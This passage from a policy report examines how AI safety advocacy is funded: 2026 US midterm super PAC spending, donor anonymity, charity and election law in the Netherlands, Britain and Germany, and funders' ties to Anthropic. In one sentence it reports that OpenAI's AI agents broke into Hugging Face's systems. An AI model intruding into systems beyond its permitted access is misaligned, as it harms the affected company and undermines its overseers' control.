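| Gage, 6 November | $44.4 million | $27.9 million | $72.3 million | Super PACs' independent spending in federal filings |
| Tech Influence Watch, 5 November | Not given | Not given | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
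| NDTV Profit, after the election | $63 million (Public First) | $54 million (Leading the Future) | $117 million | Each network's overall effort |

The second row comes from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which used Transformer's campaign finance tracker. The third comes from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The last comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own half of that row.

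None of these counts is final, since the committees' post-election reports weren't due until 3 December. The counts also don't fully agree. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, more than Gage's figure for the whole industry side three weeks later. The two figures may cover different committees. Some of NDTV Profit's larger sum went to state races, such as $2 million of adverts for Florida's next governor, which wouldn't appear in a count of House and Senate races.

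Spending totals can also count the same money twice if they include both a committee's transfers to other committees and the adverts those transfers later paid for. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, but $47 million of that went to other committees.

Even so, Gage's figures suggest that the safety side and its allies spent about 1.6 times as much as the industry side on independent campaigning in federal races. That would have seemed unlikely in the spring, when Leading the Future claimed to have raised $140 million. Part of the money never arrived. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI's staff, and the main committee reported no new donations from July to September. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

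The industry's political money extends far beyond these committees, though. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put Andreessen and Horowitz's total giving at $116 million, mainly to help Republicans. The safety side leads only among groups that campaign specifically about AI.

### Did the money change any results?

Candidates who favour AI regulation did well in November, but so did Democrats of almost every kind. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. In a year like that, a committee that attacked Republicans in close races would probably have looked successful whatever was in its adverts.

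*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Tomorrow Together won all six races it spent money on. All five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed also lost. The national swing is a weaker explanation for Guardrails Alliance's record, because the group also opposed some Democrats, but five races are too few to prove much.

A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than their side in the AI fight. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them. The biggest loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The money wasn't enough for her to win, but her defeat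 doesn't show whether AI was the cause.

Win rates are even less informative, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won (85%), with two races still uncalled at the time of the count, compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59%). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A committee that backs near-certain winners gets an excellent record but changes very little, except perhaps its access to the winners.

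Primaries are a better test because the candidates belong to the same party. The most expensive one was in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation", so defeating Bores still left Leading the Future with a nominee who supported regulation.

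Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina is a more plausible success for AI safety spending. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help her. NDTV Profit describes her win as narrow, so that much advertising could easily have mattered. But Miller and colleagues write that she "sailed to primary victory", in which case she may have won without the committee's help.

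Leading the Future's spending also did not guarantee that politicians would agree with its funders. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect whom its adverts supported, came out in favour of state AI regulations that the funders oppose. The network also spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

Local ballot measures give a clearer view of what voters wanted, because people could vote on them without choosing a party. Forty of 41 measures on data centres went against the industry. But opposing a local data centre doesn't necessarily mean supporting safety tests on the most advanced models. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more people named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim doesn't think AI decided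 people's votes outside certain local contests.

The effect on legislators may matter more than the effect on voters, and it will take longer to see. Bores told The Intercept that the spending on his race had helped "elevate the issue of AI". A former adviser to President Biden told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear angry voters more than industry money. But the industry's task is easier, because it only has to block a bill at one stage, while safety groups have to get one through both houses and past the president. Leading the Future's spokesman said that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A safety group that spends as much as the industry therefore doesn't gain as much influence.

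### The argument over anonymous donors

A super PAC has to name its donors, but if a 501(c)(4) gives it money, the public may see only the 501(c)(4)'s name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objected that Public First Action was doing this. The group had given super PACs at least $5.5 million by the spring. Anthropic, its only publicly known donor, had forbidden the group to use its donation in federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from people whose names voters didn't know. *Transformer* found this hard to reconcile with the group listing "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

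Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million more in the second quarter, according to filings reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If that doesn't overlap with the earlier money, the total was about $15 million by the end of June. People inside the safety movement also noticed the gap. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed it out when the linked super PACs had spent only $3.48 million.

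Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, and therefore under his own name, told *Transformer* that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He's right that it is common in Washington, and nobody has shown that it was illegal, but *Transformer* was accusing the group of inconsistency, not lawbreaking.

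A better reply is that the two kinds of disclosure have different purposes. *Transformer* conceded that disclosure by AI companies is meant to reveal dangerous, possibly catastrophic, products, while disclosure in elections is meant to prevent corruption. A group can want AI companies to disclose more without having promised to reform election disclosure. Voters still have a reason to ask who paid for an advert, especially when it is about a company's regulators and the donor might own shares in that company or its rivals.

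*Transformer* also compared Public First Action unfavourably with Leading the Future, whose super PAC named all its donors. But Leading the Future also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors. By October, The Intercept had found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Neither network is now a good model of openness, and the donors of the $15 million are still unknown.

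Anthropic's restriction on its gifts doesn't fully separate the company from the election work. If a 501(c)(4) may spend 40% of its money on elections, every $60 it spends on public education allows it to spend $40 on campaigning. Anthropic's $40 million could therefore allow about $26.7 million of election spending with other donors' money. Nothing suggests that this was Anthropic's purpose, and a 501(c)(4) with no election work would need the same kind of gift. But this effect helps explain why the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI companies, executives and investors that gave more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and undisclosed-money groups.

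Public First Action could settle most of the dispute by asking anyone who wants to pay for election adverts to give directly to its super PACs, as Cohen did. It would probably lose some donors. Keeping donors anonymous may also become more damaging to the candidates it helps. In November, the Democratic National Committee presented a rule for its 2028 presidential primary that would bar candidates from the party's official debates unless they denounce certain adverts from super PACs and 501(c)(4)s. The rule covers adverts for or against candidates in the primary, so a group could still run adverts only about AI policy.

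## What rules apply to groups outside the United States?

PauseAI is Dutch, and PauseAI UK and ControlAI work through British companies, so the US limits on lobbying by charities don't apply to them directly. Each country sets its own rules on how political a charity may be and which donations qualify for tax relief.

### PauseAI's Dutch foundation

PauseAI is a *stichting*, a Dutch foundation with a board but no voting members. In the discussion thread *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, an organiser explained that he lived in the Netherlands and that other campaign groups, such as Greenpeace, had their legal headquarters there.

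The foundation has had ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for public benefit organisations, since it began. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, according to *Application for a decision*, the form for requesting the status from the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst). An ANBI may not seek a profit, and no more than 10% of its work may serve private interests, according to a government document from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

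ANBIs must also publish information about themselves. PauseAI posts its policy plan, the names of its three unpaid board members and an outline of how it uses its money. It promised an annual report within six months of the end of its long first financial year, so its earliest donors could have waited more than two years for one. PauseAI also promises to hold no more capital than it reasonably needs to continue its work. This allows a reserve to cover salaries, but not an endowment like the Future of Life Institute's.

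The tax deduction does little for small donors. According to Giving What We Can's *Tax deductibility of donations*, people who make one-off gifts can deduct only the part above €60 or 1% of their income. The average gift to PauseAI's stipend appeal was €231, and a donor who gave that amount and earned more than €23,100 could deduct none of it unless they also gave to other charities.

Donors can avoid the threshold by agreeing in writing to make at least five regular payments of a fixed amount. They can deduct up to €1.5 million a year this way, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026*, a legal guide. Such agreements would suit PauseAI because they provide predictable income for years.

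ANBI status has no equivalent of the American limit on lobbying spending. PauseAI's 2026 plan openly includes protests, policy research and training for volunteer advocates.

A dispute over Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that blocks roads, shows how much protest the Dutch rules allow. A parliamentary motion called on the government to withdraw the group's ANBI status. The responsible minister replied that this wasn't possible, because suspicions, or behaviour that doesn't match the usual idea of public benefit, aren't grounds for withdrawal. *Niet intrekken ANBI-status Extinction Rebellion berust op onwil*, an opinion article in Wynia's Week, reports his reply and criticises the decision.

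The tax authority can withdraw the status after a conviction for certain deliberate crimes. It can also do so if it has good reason to doubt the integrity of an organisation or its leaders and they can't produce a certificate of good conduct within sixteen weeks. PauseAI's leaflets and marches clearly don't give grounds for withdrawal, but a Dutch group that practised civil disobedience, as Stop AI does in the United States, would have to be more careful.

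A committee advising the Dutch government also argued for restraint, according to a parliamentary paper in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette. The committee said that civil society groups sometimes defend interests that conflict with government policy, and that the tax authority is the wrong body to weigh fundamental rights.

### The British choice between a charity and a company

In England and Wales, the rules depend mainly on an organisation's purpose rather than how much it spends on lobbying. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* allows a charity to campaign for a new law if this supports its charitable purposes, and even to put all its resources into political activity for a while. But a charity may not exist in order to change the law, and it may never support a party or a candidate.

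The Commission would refuse to register a group set up to oppose a new airport runway, but it would accept an environmental group that opposed the government's airport policy as part of wider work.

For AI safety groups, the most relevant example is an organisation that campaigned to end all animal experiments in the UK. The courts decided it wasn't charitable, because it could achieve its aim only by changing the law. They also thought a ban might harm the public by holding back medical research. A group whose sole aim is to ban superintelligence would face both objections, since supporters of the technology also promise medical advances.

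ControlAI operates in Britain as a private company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that many non-profits use. The Charity Commission lists this form as an option for campaigners who want to pursue political purposes freely. ControlAI doesn't explain its choice, but charitable status would be hard to reconcile with its main campaign, which urges people to ask their MPs for a law prohibiting superintelligence and invites parliamentarians to introduce ControlAI's bill.

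PauseAI UK is also a company. It says it has no registered charity because of its political activity. That explanation is a little too simple, because charities may engage in political activity. Its single demand is probably the bigger obstacle. PauseAI UK sees having that demand in its name as a good safeguard against watering it down, but the name also makes it harder to present a pause as just one way of achieving a broader charitable purpose.

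Because these groups are companies rather than charities, they can't claim Gift Aid, a scheme that lets charities reclaim basic-rate tax on donations. Gift Aid adds 25p to every £1 an eligible taxpayer gives, according to *What is Gift Aid?*, a page for donors from the Balfour Project, a charity. PauseAI UK raised £13,000 in two months, and Gift Aid could have added up to £3,250, enough to cover about three weeks of its minimal spending.

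The difference is larger for richer donors, who can claim further tax relief themselves. If someone who pays tax at 40% gives £100 to a charity, the charity receives £125 and the donor gets £25 back, so the gift costs £75. A campaign company would receive only £75 from a gift that cost the donor the same amount, so it would have to do about 1.7 times as much good with each pound to match the charity.

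A group can also combine the two forms. The Commission accepts charities that work alongside a separate campaign organisation, much like the American pairs of 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) groups. The charity could educate the public about AI while the company lobbied for a ban.

British charities have no fixed limit on political spending, but the Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* defines political activity much more broadly than American tax law defines lobbying. The table compares the two definitions.

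| Activity | American charity | Charity in England or Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Asking legislators to pass an AI bill | Lobbying, within a limit | Political activity, allowed if it supports the charity's purpose |
| Asking the government for an AI treaty before negotiations begin | Not lobbying | Political activity |
| Trying to change a regulator's policy on AI | Not lobbying | Political activity |
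| Pressing an AI company to test its models | Not lobbying | Not political activity |
| Supporting a candidate | Banned | Banned |

A watchdog like The Midas Project, which mostly targets companies, might therefore find it easier to register as a British charity than a group that seeks a treaty would. The watchdog would still need a charitable purpose.

Some charities are also overly cautious and tend to censor their own campaigns, according to the Charity Commission's guidance. In *Charities and campaigning* (2026), the Commission promised to keep standing by charities' right to campaign, despite growing hostility towards people who work for them.

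### Spending near British elections

British companies and charities must both follow election law. The Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023), a draft of the official code of practice, explains the rules for organisations that campaign around general elections without fielding candidates. The rules cover spending that a reasonable person would regard as intended to influence how people vote. This includes spending to help candidates who support a particular policy, even if an advert doesn't name them.

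The rules apply for the 365 days up to and including polling day. If the prime minister calls an early election, the period starts retrospectively, but earlier spending counts only if it seemed intended to influence votes at the time. The main thresholds are:

- £700, the most that an individual or organisation without the required UK connection may spend
- £10,000, above which a group must register with the Electoral Commission
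- £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, above which a registered group must report its spending and donations
- £700,000, the maximum across the UK, according to the law firm Stone King

Public First spent about $15 million on a single New York primary, many times the British maximum for an entire general election. PauseAI's Dutch foundation would not be allowed to spend even £1,000 on British election adverts.

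Most AI safety campaigning falls outside these rules. An ongoing campaign about an issue is unlikely to count if it doesn't encourage people to vote a particular way. Emails to people who signed up for them don't count, so ControlAI can write to its British subscribers about a bill during an election year. But its spending on public adverts urging people to vote for candidates who had signed its statement would almost certainly count.

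A charity that follows charity law is unlikely to meet the test in most circumstances, according to Electoral Commission guidance quoted in Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non-party campaigners*.

The rules may become stricter. *The Rycroft Review*, Philip Rycroft's 2026 report to the government on foreign money in politics, pointed out that groups spending less than £10,000 on regulated campaigning can accept money from anyone, including foreign donors. Groups also don't have to report campaign spending outside election periods. Rycroft recommended year-round rules on who may fund campaigns, annual reports from larger campaigners, and a broader definition of campaigning. He was concerned about year-round political activity, including efforts to persuade governments to adopt policies, which is what ControlAI does.

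The government accepted the recommendation but promised only consultation and further work on the rules for these groups. Its response, *The Rycroft Review* (MHCLG, 2026), warns against placing undue burdens on civic advocacy. In September, MHCLG, the ministry responsible for election law, announced a new team to examine third-party campaigning, among other risks (*Protecting UK democracy from hostile actors and foreign interference*, 2026). An elections bill with other new donation rules was still before the House of Lords in late November, according to Kambo's *Loose ends* (2026).

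If ministers adopted a broad version of Rycroft's proposal and extended the donor rules to ordinary issue campaigns, PauseAI UK and ControlAI might have to replace foreign money with British donations. PauseAI UK used to get all its running costs from the Netherlands, and ControlAI's only publicly known backer, Jaan Tallinn, is Estonian. The government hasn't proposed extending the rules that far.

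Rycroft also recommended banning foreign-funded political adverts online. Ministers agree with the aim but are moving slowly, because new restrictions in the European Union and Canada made major platforms less willing to carry any political adverts. If that happened in Britain, even a well-funded group could struggle to find anywhere to run its adverts.

### Germany's stricter rules

German tax law gives charities less room for political activity. In 2019 the Federal Fiscal Court ruled against Attac, a group critical of globalisation that had campaigned on issues such as a financial transaction tax. The court held that influencing politics isn't a charitable purpose in itself, and that a group can't make general political campaigning charitable by calling it education.

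A German charity may take political positions that serve a purpose listed in the tax code, such as science or consumer protection. AI safety isn't listed, so a German campaign for a pause in AI development would have to fit under another listed purpose or go without tax-deductible donations. A group that doesn't need the tax relief can lobby without charitable status, as ControlAI does.

### How donors can give across borders

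An American who gives directly to PauseAI's Dutch foundation gets no US tax deduction, because the deduction generally covers only gifts to American charities. There are several ways around this.

The simplest way for Americans to make a tax-deductible gift to a foreign group is to give to its American sister organisation. PauseAI suggests that American donors give to PauseAI US and say they would prefer the money to support the Dutch foundation. That preference can't be binding, because the gift is deductible only if the American charity controls the money. The donor therefore has to trust PauseAI US to pass the money on, even though it may need the money itself.

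An American fiscal sponsor can also accept a tax-deductible gift and use it for a foreign project that it has approved. PauseAI UK has sought money in this way through Manifund, an American charity. Intermediary charities such as CAF America check the foreign recipient, then make it a grant from the donor's gift, usually after taking a fee.

Private foundations and donor-advised funds can also rely on an "equivalency determination", a qualified tax practitioner's written opinion that a foreign organisation is equivalent to an American public charity. PauseAI has one from NGOsource, a service that specialises in them, so each funder does not have to investigate PauseAI separately. Such opinions expire; the one for NLnet, another Dutch foundation, was valid only until the end of 2024.

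An equivalency determination also subjects a foreign group to some of the American limits. The group must keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its work and stay out of election campaigns. PauseAI could lobby more under Dutch law, but it might then find it harder to get grants from American foundations.

Donors in some other countries have similar routes. PauseAI directs British donors to the Charities Aid Foundation and German donors to Stiftungen.org, both of which pass money to charities abroad. Norwegian donors have no such route, because Norway gives tax relief only for gifts to organisations it has approved.

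Under these rules, a British taxpayer may be able to get tax relief on a gift to the Dutch PauseAI foundation, or to PauseAI US through a British intermediary, but not on a gift to PauseAI UK. The intermediary must ensure that the money funds work that British law considers charitable, so donors can't use this route to get tax relief for funding a British lobbying campaign.

### The European AI & Society Fund

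European groups can also seek money from the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations and supports organisations that try to influence AI policy. According to the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, it raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months. It has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to organisations in 27 countries. Its partners include the Hewlett Foundation and the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which means that much of this money comes from outside the small group of donors who fund most AI safety work.

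The European AI & Society Fund wants AI to serve "people, planet and society", a much broader aim than preventing catastrophe. Its grantees work on surveillance, discrimination, children's safety and the environmental harm from data centres. The fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* describes two-year grants averaging about €129,000. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties received €200,000 to press for enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and the European Disability Forum received €160,000.

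None of the grants it describes is for work on human extinction or a pause in AI development. One recipient, European Digital Rights, plans to challenge "AI hype", which could put it at odds with campaigners who warn that superintelligence may be close. An AI safety group would probably have a better chance of a grant for a project on enforcing the AI Act, where its interests overlap with those of digital rights groups.

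Even a successful applicant would need other funders. The average grant is about €64,000 a year, and the fund renewed grants for only 14 of the 24 existing grantees that submitted proposals. The Future of Life Institute's reported gifts to PauseAI in 2025 were more than twice the Irish council's two-year grant.

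## Does the source of the money limit what advocates can say?

A group that gets most of its income from two or three donors has an obvious reason not to annoy them. Many AI safety donors own shares in AI companies or are close to people who run them, so critics worry that the groups criticise those companies less than they should. Some funders also set conditions on what grantees may say in public. Opponents of regulation call the groups a front for a handful of billionaires.

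### How the donors are tied to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes this link and many smaller ones. For example, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined. Transformer disclosed in the article that Coefficient is its own main funder.

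Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued his and Cari Tuna's stake at about $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year to direct any large return to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They hold no stake in OpenAI, though their foundation gave its non-profit $30 million in 2017.

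Moving the shares means the couple won't get richer if Anthropic does well, but their philanthropy might still have more to give. This is still a conflict of interest, though weaker than a personal one. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so the stake is probably worth far more now, unless the vehicle has sold some of it.

Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the same funding round and sits on Anthropic's board as an observer, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Tallinn has said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He has acknowledged that investing in Anthropic could look like approval, and that this made him hesitate.

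Some people with ties to Anthropic have become campaigners. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, left the company in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he sat on a panel about how to explain AI catastrophe to ordinary people. A group that refused to deal with anyone connected to an AI company would exclude some of the industry's best-informed critics.

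The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct tie to an AI company of any large funder. It owns part of OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience team. A group that wanted to campaign against OpenAI would be taking a risk by depending on the foundation's money.

### What the stock market listings add

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, after raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. When the company was worth $380 billion in February, Transformer estimated the combined pledges at $37.8 billion, assuming each founder held about 1.8% of the shares. At the listing valuation, the same holdings would make the pledges worth about $150 billion. The real figure is probably lower, because issuing new shares reduces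 existing shareholders' percentages, and the pledges aren't legally binding.

Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has promised to match some of their donations. In October the company said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. Before the listing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* valued that stake at $75 billion to $100 billion, and the lower figure matches the price at which Anthropic listed. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares in total will go to the "public good". That would be about $300 billion.

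No one knows how much of this donors will give away each year. Alexander Berger projects about $40 billion a year for all causes. If he is right, even 1% of that would give advocacy groups about $400 million a year.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Most of Coefficient's money still comes from Facebook shares, so the example is weaker than her argument, but the argument will get stronger as Anthropic's founders and staff start giving.

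This money could affect what advocates say even if nobody at Anthropic threatened them. A director who hopes for a grant next year might leave the company's name out of a press release. That kind of caution leaves no record, so it is hard to prove or rule out.

The new money may also change the field without influencing any particular group. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund won't support lobbying or political giving, although the company itself has given to Public First Action. If most of the new wealth goes to technical research, advocates could still say what they like but become a much smaller part of AI safety. This seems more likely than direct pressure, because it only requires donors to fund the kind of work they already know.

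### What the safeguards cover

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026, it announced that it will give any shares it receives from future investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. According to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

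The arrangement removes the most obvious conflict, in which a funder pays for policy work that raises the value of its own shares, but an indirect one remains. Coefficient has supported the malaria charity for 15 years, so valuable shares could eventually replace grants that Coefficient would otherwise have made, freeing money for its other causes. That effect is slow, and it would be an unlikely reason to distort an AI policy grant.

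Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests. Coefficient's lawyers can then recommend telling the other approvers about a conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the person off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

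| Funder | Safeguard | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Gives away shares from its future AI and biosecurity investments | The Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved in 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | Staff disclose personal and financial ties | Donors, whom the public summary doesn't mention |
| Astralis Foundation | Takes no money from major AI companies or their employees | Former employees and outside investors |
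| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Takes no money from AI companies | Employees and shareholders who give their own money |

The Astralis Foundation has the strictest of these rules, and keeping it will mean giving up more money over time. Astralis also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. FLI can keep its rule because Vitalik Buterin's gift came from cryptocurrency. A small protest group without an endowment may have to turn down most of the available funding if it refuses all money connected to AI.

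### Do funded groups criticise Anthropic?

The day before Anthropic's listing, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, according to *AISN #86*, an issue of its newsletter. In its earlier press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the organisation mentioned only joining a coalition.

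The centre's funding makes this case a useful test. Open Philanthropy gave it general support in 2022 and 2023, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for its lobbying arm in 2025. So a group with money from two early Anthropic investors helped lead the sharpest public attack on the company, when it could most damage Anthropic's share price.

Other signers had even more reason to keep quiet. Nate Soares is president of MIRI, which had received $10 million from Moskovitz earlier that year. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, apparently the organisation to which Coefficient announced a $160 million grant in July. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, went further than the statement by urging people to think twice before buying shares and risking "the lives of their loved ones" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*,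 2026). If investors had listened, AI safety donors would have had less money to give away.

The statement doesn't prove that everyone feels free to speak. FLI has an endowment and MIRI had about three years of savings after its recent gifts, so both could survive losing a donor. The groups most likely to stay silent are those with two months of money left, and nobody can tell whether such a group kept quiet because it was afraid, lacked time, or thought Anthropic was better than its rivals.

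Some signers had no stake in AI safety funding. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, names Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. Their signatures are weak evidence of whether grantees feel able to criticise a donor.

The Center for AI Safety believes the problem is serious. It argues in its newsletter that Anthropic has had relatively little criticism from AI safety organisations, partly because people fear losing future grants or jobs. That is plausible, and the centre knows the field well. But it also describes Anthropic's leadership as "roughly" the only funder of AI safety, which is wrong on any ordinary reading. Coefficient supplies most of the money, mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, who are investors in Anthropic but don't lead it.

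SaferAI, a non-profit that scores AI companies on how they manage risk, offers another test. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has nonetheless downgraded Anthropic three times. The article argues that the arrangement is a problem whatever the scores, and compares it with a drug company's early investor paying the institute that evaluates the drug. SaferAI should publish a conflict-of-interest policy, as the article recommends, but the three downgrades are fairly good evidence that Tallinn's money doesn't stop it from criticising Anthropic.

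Transformer is a similar case. Coefficient pays most of its costs, yet Transformer has published a long article on the danger that Anthropic's wealth will influence Coefficient's field, and another attacking Public First Action for hiding its donors.

### When funders object to what people say

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the clearest public conditions on speech. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs its rounds, doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It also won't recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

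Few people would object to the rule on violence. The rule on inflaming debate is harder to apply, because campaigns against powerful companies usually make somebody angry, and a group that believes AI could kill everyone can't say so without upsetting someone. It's unclear whether Tegmark's remark about loved ones would break the rule. He thinks it accurately describes the risk, but an Anthropic employee might call it inflammatory.

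In October 2026, three days after announcing its results, the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, citing public statements of his that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received an early Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the grant.

The notice, as Manifund quotes it, doesn't identify the statements. Other grantees therefore know that a remark can lose them a grant, but not what kind of remark. American tax law is much clearer, because a charity can look up which words turn an advert into lobbying. A cautious director who can't look up the fund's rule will probably avoid more kinds of remark than the fund intended.

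Even so, this was one withdrawal in a round of 115 grants, and Wentworth is a researcher, not a campaigner. Donors are entitled to stop paying someone whose views they find repellent. Refusals that nobody hears about may matter more. If Survival and Flourishing Corp declined to process a grant because of something provocative, the applicant couldn't easily find out that this was the reason.

Most funders influence what advocates say by choosing whom to fund. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator, for instance, prioritises content about the AI industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems, and loss of control. Someone who wants to make videos about copyright can see that they should apply elsewhere. Such preferences are legitimate, and publishing them saves time for both applicants and funders.

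Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy caused more trouble because the boundary was unclear. Commenting on Luke Muehlhauser's post, one reader defended the foundation's right to refuse work that conflicts with its values, but argued that a funder so important to the field should be open about what it won't pay for, so that other donors could fill the gap and people could avoid taking jobs that depend on funding that won't come. Good Ventures has since become willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre work, case by case.

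### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the broadest accusation in November 2025, when he argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that she had documented hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

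At that point Weiss-Blatt put these donors' giving at more than $1 billion. The total on her map has since reached $2.879 billion. That figure is easy to misread because it covers giving to the whole field of AI risk, including both laboratories that test whether AI models lie and groups that organise marches.

A rough estimate suggests that only a small part of Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion total could be advocacy funding. Manifund counts about $566 million in AI safety giving in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to $2.83 billion, almost the same as Weiss-Blatt's total, and most of that money pays for research and training. Advocacy groups got about 17% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. If that share held for the entire $2.879 billion, advocacy would have received about $490 million. The true amount is probably much lower, because the fund is more willing to support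 advocacy than most funders are.

Another critic, the conservative group Bull Moose Project, claims that a network of donors around Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes these figures from a New York Post article.

The $37.8 billion is exactly what Transformer estimated in February for the pledges of Anthropic's co-founders. They haven't paid out most of that money, and they have promised it to philanthropy in general. It's odd to count the future donations of people who run an AI company as money for fighting AI. The $5.9 billion also looks too high for AI safety alone, and it probably includes a lot of global health spending. Moskovitz and Tuna had given away a little over $4 billion for all causes by late 2025, according to Forbes India, and the largest share went to global health.

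The Bull Moose Project also counts more than $611 million in political giving. That is nearly 13 times what the safety side had spent on the 2026 elections by mid-October ($48 million), so most of it probably had little to do with AI.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $566 million | Manifund | AI safety giving in 2025 by the funders in its main table |
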